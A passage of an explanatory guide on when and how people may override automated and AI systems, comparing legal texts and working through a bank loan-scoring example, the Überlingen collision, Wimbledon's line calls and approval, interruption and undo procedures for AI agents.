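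The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was not a weapon, so the directive did not require that anyone be able to challenge its claim, even though armed personnel were preparing to act on it.

The policy may soon change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If this became practice, an action would no longer need a person to start it, and a wrong one would proceed unless the operator noticed and stopped it.

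A presidential memorandum of early June reportedly gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. This detail needs confirmation because it comes from *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of the same report on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for the directive's definitions to be updated. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer edition.

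### The texts compared

| Text | Who must hold the power | What it must allow | Duty to use it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training and authority | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system | None for a single output, but the deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
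| GDPR, Article 22 | Somebody at the organisation responsible for the decision | Reconsidering an automated decision that the person affected contests | To intervene on request, not to change the result | Applies now; the Commission has proposed new wording |
| California, section 7001(e) | The human decision-maker | Making or changing the decision after analysing the output and other information | None; without human involvement, the rules on automated decisions apply | In effect; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
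| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Staff whom the bank names | Overriding the inputs or outputs of a credit rating, in situations the bank has documented | None, but the bank must record overrides and analyse their results | Applies now |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | None stated, but the law of war may require them to call off an attack | 2023 text; an update is reportedly due |
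| Shared by all five | A person, not another model | Some influence on the outcome | No text says how sure the person must be | |

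## Who may override what, and where the right should end

A bank could let the loan officer correct the baker's score herself, require her team leader's approval, have two people decide together, or send the case to a reviewer who has never met the baker. Requiring another person's agreement will prevent some wrongful overrides, but also some justified ones.

### Four ways to assign the authority

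An operator who decides alone can act quickly and is usually close to the evidence. This arrangement works well for errors that she can prove from a record, such as the missing zero, and for results that the bank can easily reverse. It works less well for forecasts, because nothing stops an officer from overriding on a feeling, and two officers may treat the same applicant differently.

When a supervisor's approval is required, it is usually required only for overrides, which makes accepting an output easier than rejecting it, even when the output is wrong. Whether the requirement helps depends on how readily the operator overrides. In the earlier example of 10,000 medical scans, Reviewer A overrode 80 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones, while the more reluctant Reviewer B overrode 40 percent and 1 percent. Suppose a supervisor approves 90 percent of their justified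 overrides and 20 percent of their wrongful ones, and a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override.

| | A alone | A with approval | B alone | B with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 100 | 140 | 300 | 320 |
| Wrongful overrides | 950 | 190 | 95 | 19 |
| Total cost | 1,950 | 1,590 | 3,095 | 3,219 |

Approval improves A's results because it prevents 760 wrongful overrides and adds only 40 missed errors. It makes B's results worse because she was already too reluctant to override. These figures leave out the supervisor's time and the overrides that staff never propose because asking is a nuisance. The supervisor also needs to see the evidence, because the officer's request alone lets him judge whether it sounds reasonable but not whether the baker earns 4,200 euros.

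When two people of equal rank examine a case, the organisation must decide whether either may reject the output alone or both must agree. If either could override, two reviewers like A, judging independently, would catch 96 percent of the wrong labels but also reject 19 percent of the right ones, at a total cost of 2,005. If both had to agree, they would catch 64 percent and reject 1 percent, at a total cost of 1,895. The total for A alone is 1,950, so the saving would hardly justify a second salary here. Requiring both to agree makes more sense when a wrongful override would do grave, irreversible harm.

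A separate reviewer has no sales target and no relationship with the applicant. If she sees overrides from the whole bank, she may also notice that five of them involve a missing zero and suspect the data import. But she knows less about each case. In Allegheny, a reviewer would have had only the notes of the hotline workers who heard the calls. Review also takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that it can delay urgent decisions, such as those in medical emergencies. To reduce the harm from delay, the bank could let the officer block the refusal letter at once and leave the new score to the reviewer.

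### Stopping, replacing and restarting

Organisations often give more people the right to stop a system than the right to replace its result or restart it. Any passenger may press the stop button on an escalator, but the operating company does not want passengers to restart it. Suspecting a fault is enough reason to stop a system, but a person who replaces its result must know a better one, and a person who restarts it must know that the fault is gone.

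Suppose the bank's model sends out refusals overnight. Stopping it needlessly costs 200 euros in delays, and letting a real fault run costs 9,800 euros. Under the threshold formula, an employee should stop the model if the chance of a fault is above 2 percent, and nobody should restart it until the chance is below 2 percent. An odd run of refusals could give any employee enough suspicion to stop the model, but only somebody who has found the fault, repaired it and tested the repair can be 98 percent sure that it is gone.

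The argument for letting many people stop an AI system holds only if stopping it causes little disruption. Tennis Canada's *ELC Procedures for Players Junior Nationals* gives the chair umpire or a roving official the final say on facts when a player asks for a review of a line call. Only the referee decides whether to discontinue the electronic line-calling system. A wrong call affects one point, but discontinuing the system changes how officials judge every later point. Likewise, a hospital may want to let any nurse block a suspicious dose, but not switch off the dosing software for every ward when staff would then have to calculate doses by hand.

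### Rights that run in one direction

A hospital might let a nurse raise a patient's urgency category on her own but require a doctor's approval to lower it. This right is one-directional, since only a move away from the safer result needs approval. Software companies can apply the same idea to accepting an AI's work. Amazon reportedly requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times. They presumably don't need approval to discard the AI's code.

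Such rules put the threshold formula into practice. If missing an emergency is much worse than treating a patient sooner than necessary, the nurse should be able to raise the category on weak evidence. But raising too many patients can make doing so less safe. Suppose ten patients are truly urgent and nurses add twenty who are not. A doctor who sees six urgent patients an hour would have seen the first ten in an hour and forty minutes. With thirty in the queue, a truly urgent patient at the end may wait almost five hours.

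People can also disagree about which result is safer. Staff at a child-welfare hotline may see an investigation as the cautious choice because it might find a child in danger. But an investigation can also frighten children, expose a family's private life and make parents afraid to ask for help later, all for no benefit if the child was safe. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only for screening out a case labelled mandatory, although its workers were already worse at correcting overstated risk than understated risk. Such a rule can reinforce the error that people are already more likely to make.

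Detaining a defendant in a bail case may protect the public, but the defendant may lose a job. Refusing a loan protects the bank, but perhaps not the applicant. Anyone who writes a right to override in only one direction should therefore state whose safety it protects. If both results can do serious harm, there is a good case for requiring the same approval for overrides in either direction.

### The Überlingen collision

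On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried a collision warning system called TCAS, which queries nearby aircraft by radio and calculates when each will be closest. If that moment is near and the vertical gap is too small, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS is a rule-based system with set thresholds, not a learned model.

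Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both warning systems announced traffic nearby |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev began to descend just as its system instructed the crew to climb; the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend |
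| 34 | The Boeing's pilot began to follow the warning |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system instructed the crew to climb faster |

All 71 people on board died. A copilot in the Tupolev's cockpit, who had no assigned role on the flight, twice pointed out that the warning was to climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

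The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions could have prevented it if both crews had followed the same set. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS warnings would also have worked, because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

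The rules therefore had to tell every crew to follow the same source. The onboard system is a better choice than the controller because he may not know that it has issued a warning. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gave this reason in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter it sent to governments two months after the collision. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report the warning, partly because the radio frequency was busy. A controller's radar is also slower to update and less accurate than the onboard system, as FlightGlobal explains.

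The pilots could not settle the conflict by looking out of the window, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at about 360 metres a second. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. ICAO cautions that even in better conditions, the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the warning.

Guidance from 1997 had already told pilots to follow the TCAS warning if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. But ICAO's operating procedures still left them "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the warning, yet described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but objected that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS.

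The current British rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a collision warning immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It separately forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, so a pilot may refuse a dangerous climb but may not descend instead. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, an aircraft that receives a warning to climb near its maximum altitude should climb at least a little. Under ICAO's procedures, warnings about stalling, sudden changes of wind and nearby ground take precedence over TCAS warnings.

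### Line calls at Wimbledon

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras that track the ball and an automated voice that announces when it is out. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, insists that the technology is not AI and needs human operators, according to Front Office Sports. On 6 July, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, the operators turned off the tracking by mistake on part of one side of Centre Court for one game.

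The system missed three calls in that game. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of those calls himself, although nobody had told him that the tracking was off. On the third, with Pavlyuchenkova one point from winning the game, Kartal hit the ball well beyond the baseline. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and Helwerth halted the match, made a phone call and then ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won it and went on to win the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

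Helwerth had the authority to call the ball out. Under the rulebook, as quoted in BBC's *'Human error'*, the umpire makes the call when the system fails to. The players repeat the point only if he cannot determine whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. If he was sure of this at the time, the rule required him to award her the point. The club maintains that he followed the established process.

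This rule gave him no power over calls that the system did make. Players could not challenge those calls either, and the tournament did not use video replays. Helwerth's authority therefore depended on whether the system was working, but he could not tell this from its silence, because it announced only balls that were out and was silent both when a ball was in and when the tracking was off.

The club then removed the operators' ability to deactivate the tracking manually, as Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025) reports. This prevents the same mistake, but a system failure in a quarterfinal later in the tournament forced another replay, according to *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts*. Somebody still needs the authority to take the tracking out of use in case it starts calling good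 balls out.

The Journal reports that the club announced visual indicators on the scoreboards for electronic line calls in 2026. The club also let players request video reviews of the umpire's own judgements, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Players still cannot challenge an electronic line call, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

### When to withhold the right

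One reason to withhold an override right is that nobody has time to check the output. TCAS instructs pilots to climb or descend only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, a deadline set by their speed. With AI models, the deployer often sets the deadline. A bank that sends refusals at two in the morning could hold them until the officers arrive. The Financial Times column describes how military AI can cut the time taken to select and attack targets from hours to minutes or even seconds, which leaves people little real control. An organisation should not create such a deadline and then use it to justify giving nobody a chance to object.

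A second reason is that several people must act consistently. ICAO's training guidance explains that when a crew ignores a TCAS warning, the other aircraft's system has fewer options and works less well than if the first aircraft had no TCAS. Few decisions about loans or benefits depend on each other in this way. If two officers treat similar applicants differently, the result may be unfair, but one officer's correction does not make the other's dangerous. Common rules or a supervisor's approval can deal with the unfairness.

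Evidence that people do worse than the system can also justify withholding the right to override, but only for the kind of override that researchers have tested. The bail judges' results support limits on replacing a tool's forecasts, but not stopping a judge from rejecting a score based on somebody else's criminal record. A provider's or organiser's confidence in its technology does not replace comparing it with people on the same cases.

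A deployer's reason for withholding an override right should be that overrides do more harm than good, not that some people fail to use the right. In a Volvo experiment mentioned in the column, almost 30 percent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. This is a good reason not to rely on drivers as the main safeguard, but removing the brake would not have helped the other 70 percent. Even where overrides do more harm than good, a law such as Article 14 of the AI Act may still require that people be able to override the system.

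### What must exist instead

Where people may not override a system, they need to know when it has failed. In Zurich, the radar was running in a reduced mode during maintenance, without its visual collision alert. The alert would have shown the danger about two and a half minutes before the crash, but the controller did not know it was off. The BFU recommended that controllers' workstations display any failure of the alert, and that the audible alert continue until the controller acknowledges it. A light that stays on while the system is working is safer than an alarm that sounds when it stops, because a system without power may be unable to sound an alarm.

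There must also be a fallback that does not depend on the same equipment. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own system about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich. He could not get through because technicians had switched off the main telephone system and incoming calls did not switch automatically to the backup. Wimbledon's fallback was better in this respect, since an umpire can watch a ball land without the cameras, but he has to know when he is responsible for the call.

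Even where people are banned from overriding single results, somebody should be able to suspend the whole system. A flight crew cannot investigate a warning from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, in the seconds before a collision, but an airline can ground an aircraft whose warnings are faulty.

### Forbidden grounds

No override right should let an operator treat people worse because of their race, sex, religion, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Discrimination law generally applies to a person's decision whether or not a model made a recommendation first. Vague grounds such as "good character" make unlawful reasons easier to hide. Some bail judges attached importance to race, which suggests that this danger is real.

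Even a legitimate ground for an override can lead to discrimination if the operator applies it selectively. Suppose a bank officer checks the recorded income only when she likes an applicant's surname. Each correction she makes is justified, but applicants with other surnames keep any faulty scores. The bank should therefore specify which cases she must check rather than let her choose.

A ban on discrimination still allows an operator to reject a discriminatory output. If a score's explanation lists the applicant's ethnicity as a reason for refusal, the output probably conflicts with a binding rule. But the operator should not quietly raise the scores of everyone in that group to compensate, because those adjustments might themselves be unlawful. The fault lies in the model's method, so the bank should suspend the model.

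The permission should also exclude overrides that serve personal interests, such as a relative's application or the officer's sales target. Nor should an officer disagree with the model now and then just to look diligent, a problem Green anticipates in criticizing agreement rates.

### Who answers for the result

The British aviation rule moves responsibility along with authority. Once a pilot reports a warning, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre, either when the pilot reports the warning or when the aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow it, whichever comes first. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they have resumed their earlier clearance or, if they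 are still returning to it, after issuing a new clearance that the crew acknowledges.

Organisations that use AI sometimes separate the two. The column quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the person who takes the blame for a failing system its "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that this can happen to doctors, and even to patients who help decide their own treatment.

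The loan officer should be accountable to the bank for making the required checks and staying within her permission. If she did both and the override still turns out badly, the bank should bear the loss. If she raised a friend's score, the bank may discipline her, but it still has to answer to anyone her decision harmed. If her team leader refuses to approve a justified correction, he should answer for the refusal.

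The officer should answer for a missed error only if checking was her job and she had the time, records and authority to do it. Otherwise, responsibility lies with the people who organised her work or designed the system. FedScoop's opinion piece similarly argues that someone at the top must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when things go wrong.

A bank that records who overrode each score should also record who accepted the others. Otherwise only overrides can be traced to a person, and accepting the score becomes the safer choice for the reviewer's career. At Wimbledon, the umpire drew criticism for replaying the point instead of making the call himself. Pavlyuchenkova suggested he had been afraid to make such a big decision, whereas Kartal thought replaying the point was the fairest solution.

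The BFU, whose task was to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, named the Tupolev crew's descent and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes of the collision. It also named the contradictory rules on TCAS and a management that had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night. Punishing only the pilots and the controller would have left both of these problems in place.

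## Writing the override procedure

An override right settles who may reject the credit model's score. The bank also needs a written procedure for what the loan officer does with the baker's application while she checks the score, and for who decides the application if she rejects the score. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests standard procedures and checklists so that reviewers assess outputs consistently.

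A complete procedure has seven steps. The operator holds the output, carries out a specified check, and accepts, rejects or refers the case. If she rejects the output, she applies the fallback, records the override, informs the people affected and reports any fault that may affect other cases.

### From the hold to a new decision

Holding an output means not acting on it until somebody decides what to do with it. The bank has to choose which outputs to hold and for how long. If it holds every loan decision until the officers arrive in the morning, all applicants wait a few hours, including those whose scores are right. Holding only refusals delays fewer applicants, but the bank can't then catch a loan that the model granted because somebody typed an extra zero.

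The usual mistake is to let a decision take effect when the hold on it expires. If the software sends the refusal letter after 24 hours unless an officer objects, a wrong refusal can go out because the officer was sick that day. An expired hold should pass the case to another person instead. Extending the wait this way works for loans because a short delay usually does little harm. A hospital that holds a suspicious dose must also decide what the patient gets in the meantime.

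Next, the procedure should specify the check and the record the officer uses for it, for example "Compare the income in the model's record with the applicant's bank statements." She then has to consult a source outside the model. An officer told only to "review the application carefully" may reread the model's explanation, find "monthly income: 420 euros" and conclude that the refusal makes sense. Checks take time, so the bank has to choose how many entries to cover. If one comparison takes three minutes and the bank receives 60 applications a day, checking one entry in each takes three hours a day, and checking five takes fifteen.

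After the check, the officer accepts the output, rejects it or refers the case. She shouldn't have to work out the threshold for overriding in each case, because the bank can do that once and write the result into her instructions. If the procedure lets her only accept or reject, an officer who is unsure will probably accept, because that takes one click. Referral takes a second person's time and delays the case. Without a named recipient and a deadline, referred cases pile up in a shared inbox.

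Rejecting a score also does not decide the application. The usual mistake at the fourth step is to have no fallback. The software then marks the application "pending", nobody is assigned to decide it, and the baker gets no answer. The officer also learns that rejecting a score only causes trouble.

Running the model again on corrected data is the easiest fallback, but it helps only if the fault lies in that one record. If the import drops zeros, a second run may drop them again, and then somebody has to assess the application by hand. The bank should work out beforehand how long it could assess every application this way. If each assessment takes 45 minutes, three officers with six free hours a day can complete 24 a day between them. With 60 applications arriving each day, the backlog grows by 36 a day and reaches 360 after two working weeks.

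The ICO lists a fallback as one option when reviewers find an issue that puts the system's competence in doubt. It also suggests agreeing on a "stand in" time, which is how long the fallback will run while developers repair the system. In this example, the bank would need either a very short stand-in time or more trained staff. Training matters because people forget how to do work that software has taken over. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes when an AI agent fails.

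### The override record

The officer should complete the record when she overrides the score, before anyone knows whether the baker will repay. The bank has to decide how much detail to ask for. A form with thirty fields will discourage overrides, while a single box for comments will produce entries that nobody can count. These eight fields are enough for the baker's case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
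| Original output | Highest risk band, refusal recommended |
| Inputs | Copy of the record as the model received it, with a monthly income of 420 euros |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Person | The loan officer; no approval required |
| Time | Score at 02:10, override at 09:40 |
| Reason code | Wrong or missing input |
| Evidence | March bank statement, page 2, showing 4,200 euros |
| Final result | Middle risk band after a second run, loan granted |

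The usual mistake is to let the correction overwrite the error. Once the officer has changed 420 to 4,200 and entered the new band, the database shows a sensible income and score, with no trace of the fault except in her memory. The record therefore needs to keep the original inputs. The model version lets the bank search for other cases that the same release scored. The two times show whether the refusal letter could already have gone out. For the evidence, a reference to the baker's bank statement is better than another copy, which would spread her personal data further.

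The reason codes should follow the six grounds for rejection, because each ground calls for a different fix. If an input was wrong, someone needs to check the data import. If the case was outside the model's population, the software should stop sending such cases to the model. If officers keep recording the same fact that the model didn't have, the bank can consider collecting it. Codes such as "disagree with score" or "customer relations" describe the officer's attitude or motive, so the bank can't use them to work out what to fix.

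The list also needs the code "other", since an officer with an unforeseen reason would otherwise have to pick a false one. But "other" is quick to choose and fits everything, so officers may use it even when a specific code applies. Suppose officers record 35 of a quarter's 100 overrides as "other", and eleven of those carry the comment "income looks off". The bank's count of wrong inputs is then eleven too low, and it may miss the faulty import. It is better to require a written explanation and a second person's approval for "other" than to set a fixed quota, which would push officers back to false codes. Somebody should read the explanations every month, and a reason that keeps coming back should get its own code.

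### Telling people and reporting faults

The bank must decide who needs to hear about the override. If it hasn't sent the refusal, the baker may only need to know that her decision will come a day late. If she has received the refusal, the bank should withdraw it, tell her that it rested on a wrong income figure and give her the new result. This will cause some embarrassment and may lead to a complaint.

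Banks can easily forget who else received the score. If the software has already passed the risk band to the department that sets overdraft limits, correcting the loan file won't correct the baker's overdraft limit. The procedure should therefore list everywhere the model's output goes.

The last step is to report a fault that may affect other cases. The usual mistake is to treat the matter as closed because the baker has her loan. The officer has to judge whether the missing zero came from one person's typing error or from the import, and she will often be unable to tell. One suspicious case should be enough for a report, because a false alarm may take up an hour of a technician's time, while an unreported fault may leave dozens of applicants with wrong scores.

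Whoever receives the report can look for other applications in which the bank statement shows exactly ten times the income in the model's record. If the search finds 41 among the last 3,000, and the bank refused 12 of them, somebody has to reopen those 12, because repairing the import won't change decisions already made.

The reviewer may also be at fault. The ICO asks organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again or overturning them, for example when a reviewer has gone rogue. If a bank discovers that an officer has been raising her friends' scores, it can find those cases only if its records name the person who made each override.

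### A sample policy for a loan-scoring model

The software holds every loan decision until an officer releases it. After one working day, the team leader takes over the case. The officer compares the income, debts and missed payments in the model's record with the applicant's documents. If an entry is wrong or the score is impossible, she corrects the record where needed and runs the model again, without needing approval. With the team leader's approval, she may also reject a score if the application falls outside the model's stated scope, if the score conflicts with a binding rule, or if a confirmed fact that the model lacks makes repayment almost certain or almost impossible. If she is unsure, she refers the case to the review team, which decides within two working days. When a new run cannot replace a rejected score, a second officer assesses the application without seeing that score.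 The first officer completes the override record before the bank informs the applicant. If she uses the code "other", she must add a written explanation and get the team leader's approval. The bank informs the applicant within one working day and withdraws any earlier letter. Staff report any fault that may affect other applications to the model's owner the same day, and the owner may suspend the model. Nobody may override a score to help a relative, meet a sales target or act on a legally protected characteristic.

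The third clause covers the missing zero, so the officer can correct it at once. The fire at the bakery falls under the fourth clause. A large supply contract probably doesn't, because it makes repayment more likely but not almost certain, so the officer would refer that case to the review team. The policy doesn't cover claims without a traceable source because this model produces only a number.

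The sixth clause is the weakest because a manual assessment may well be less accurate than a working model. The bank would have to compare their accuracy before relying on the clause for more than a few cases.

### Two clauses that fail

Many policies would replace most of this with two sentences: "Staff may use their judgment" and "Overrides should be rare." Both sound reasonable but are hard to apply.

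Suppose the baker's file, with its income of 420 euros, reaches a bank whose policy contains only the first sentence. One officer compares the figure with the bank statements, corrects it and runs the model again. A colleague takes "judgment" to mean an overall impression. He reads the file, assumes there must be a good basis for the model's refusal and lets it go out. A third officer, who knows the baker, approves the loan without opening the statements. All three have used their judgment, so the bank can't say which of them broke the policy. It is also unclear from the policy whether the first officer may correct the income herself, and a cautious officer might leave it alone.

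The second sentence's requirement that overrides be rare does harm when the model is wrong most often. Suppose the import drops a zero from the applicant's income in 30 of the week's 200 applications. By Wednesday an officer has corrected nine scores, while her colleagues, who don't check incomes, have corrected none. The tenth faulty file she finds is the baker's. If she takes "rare" seriously, she will let the refusal stand, although she could prove the error in three minutes. An officer who makes only two overrides a year, both for cousins, would still meet the requirement.

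The number of justified overrides depends on how often the model is wrong, which the officer doesn't control. The bank could instead require the model's owner to examine the import after ten corrections of the same entry in a week, so that a high number counts against the model before it counts against the officer.

### The Spanish guideline on human oversight

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, advises on the same problem in a non-binding guideline on Article 14 of the AI Act (AESIA, 2025). It distinguishes human intervention before an action takes effect from intervention afterwards, when a person can only reverse it. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate actions beforehand, even when there are many, because their effects on fundamental rights may be hard to undo. The sample policy likewise holds every decision until an officer releases it.

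The two also agree on part of what should be recorded. AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took, so that a correction would not overwrite an error. AESIA leaves the details of the log to a separate guide on Article 12.

The guideline is stronger than the sample policy on suspension. It calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. The sample policy lets the model's owner suspend the model, but it has no plan for the 60 applications that will arrive the next day. A bank that adopted the policy would need to add such a plan.

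The guideline is much less specific about individual cases. It gives reviewers no grounds for rejecting an output, no deadline, and no instructions for cases they can't decide. It calls on deployers to write the procedure themselves. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of aid for families, and a public official validates each amount using economic and social information about the family. The example doesn't specify which discrepancies would justify a different amount.

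Its other example, an insulin pump, shows why a procedure should say which source to check a result against. In the guideline's opening scenario, a physical fault in the device produces wrong blood values, and the system proposes an unsuitable dose. The guideline later recommends that a doctor validate or adjust each dose using the blood values the system has collected. If the sensor is faulty, those values are wrong, and an unsuitable dose may still fit them. A better instruction would tell the doctor when to get a separate blood test.

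Under the guideline, a doctor in a training exercise should spot a deliberately wrong dose, mark it as an error and enter the correct one. In a real case, a doctor may know a dose is wrong but need another test before she can choose the right one, so she must be able to reject a dose without replacing it immediately.

AESIA last revised the guideline on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus amendment. That amendment is now law, so anyone using the guideline should check for a newer edition.

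### When the model is an agent

So far, the procedure covers outputs that can wait for review. An AI agent acts as it works, so by the time someone finds an error, the agent may have taken twenty more steps that depend on it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that agents work with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what users want.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to clean up about 500 pairs of customer records that look like duplicates. The agent is to merge each pair, delete the old records and email the customer to confirm. It treats two people with the same name and address as one person. The baker and her daughter share a name and live above the bakery, so the agent merges their records, and the daughter's several missed card payments now appear in her mother's record.

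The bank can require approval before a step, interrupt the task, undo completed steps or withdraw the agent's access.

Singapore's framework covers all four. The government announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

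### Approval before an irreversible step

Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users may add their own limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no presents the Singaporean approach as an alternative to constant supervision, arguing that people should set limits and stopping rules in advance and step in only at critical or irreversible points.

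Such points may be few. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and its public interface for developers. According to jc-aiwiki, a second-hand summary of the study, 0.8 percent of the agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a database query) through that interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would stop for approval about eight times in 1,000 calls. The bank's agent emails a customer after every merger, so it would stop far more often unless the bank approved the text and the list of recipients together.

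Some companies sort whole tasks by risk. In a case study in the framework, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether the company could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it before anything happens. The agent is barred from the remaining 10 percent, such as changes to security settings.

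IMDA doesn't report how many errors Dayos's agent made, so the case shows only how a company can divide the work. The first category is also questionable, because Dayos counts a request for access as fully reversible. It can withdraw the access later, but it can't make someone forget a file they have already read.

An approval request has to let the approver find the error. The bank's employee would learn almost nothing from "Merge 500 duplicate records?" and would struggle to check a log of all 500 pairs. IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear while stating the risk. A useful request might read: "Delete the older records of 25 customers. This is permanent. In three of the pairs, the dates of birth differ." The employee would open those three pairs first and find the baker and her daughter. She should also be able to edit the agent's plan, for example by adding the date of birth to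 its test for duplicates, instead of having to approve or reject the whole plan. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests a written justification before a person approves or rejects.

How long an approval lasts also matters. Tencent's coding agent, another case in the framework, may read files without asking. Permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If the bank's employee approves one batch of deletions, her approval should not cover the next batch, which she hasn't seen.

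Finally, the bank needs a rule for when the approver cannot be reached. IMDA recommends denying the action by default in that case, and also when no approval policy exists for a new kind of action. This suits the customer database, because duplicate records can stay there until morning. It would not suit an insulin pump, because giving no dose can also harm the patient. Such a system needs a safe interim action or a second approver.

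### Interrupting a task

People can't approve every step, and they may notice an error only after the agent has started work. If the agent merges a pair every two seconds and an employee takes five minutes to notice the fault and press "stop", the agent will have merged 150 pairs. If it has to pause after every 25 pairs, it can make at most 25 wrong merges before somebody looks at them, but it will pause 20 times over the whole task.

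The agent should stop between pairs of records, because if it has copied the daughter's card to her mother's record but not yet linked the payments, neither record is correct. The bank must also check what else is still running, since emails may be waiting in a queue and a second agent may be working through another part of the list.

The response can depend on how serious the warning is. Under the Singaporean framework, low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may halt the agent until a person has assessed them. The framework also mentions termination and a fallback for catastrophic malfunctions. For example, an attempt by the agent to open records outside its task should stop the work at once, but an oddly formatted postcode can wait for the next scheduled review.

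An agent can also stop itself to ask a question. On complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. This helps when the agent recognises that something is unclear. It probably would not have helped in the bank's case, because the two women met the agent's test for a duplicate and so the agent had no reason to ask.

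### Undoing completed steps

The agent has to stop before anyone undoes a merge, or it may merge the same two records again. Somebody then needs a list of what the agent did. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete. For the customer database, each log entry should contain the old and new values, the agent and its version, and the person who approved the step.

An "undo" function may not reverse every change. Anthropic's coding agent saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, these track only changes made with the agent's own editing tools. If the agent changed a file by running a command on the command line, rewinding does not restore it. A user who assumes that it did could continue with a mixture of old and new files. Anyone who relies on such a function should compare the result with a separate backup or a list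 of changes.

The bank could restore the whole customer database from last night's backup, but that would also erase every correct change staff made today. Reversing the mergers one at a time from the log is slower but preserves the day's work. The best time to prepare for reversals is before the task starts, by having the agent mark old records as inactive and keep them for 30 days. A wrong merger then takes minutes to reverse.

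People can remedy other steps but not undo them. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. The bank can't recall its message telling the baker that it had combined her accounts, but it can send a correction. If the message also contained her daughter's card details, the correction won't restore the daughter's privacy.

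| The agent's step | Before it happens | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a merger | No approval | Discard the proposal |
| Merge two records and keep the originals | One approval for each batch of 25 | Restore both records from the log |
| Delete the originals after 30 days | A separate approval for each batch | Restore them from a backup, if one exists |
| Email the customers | Approval of the text and recipients | Send a correction |
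| Close an account | The agent may not do this | A person has to reopen the account |

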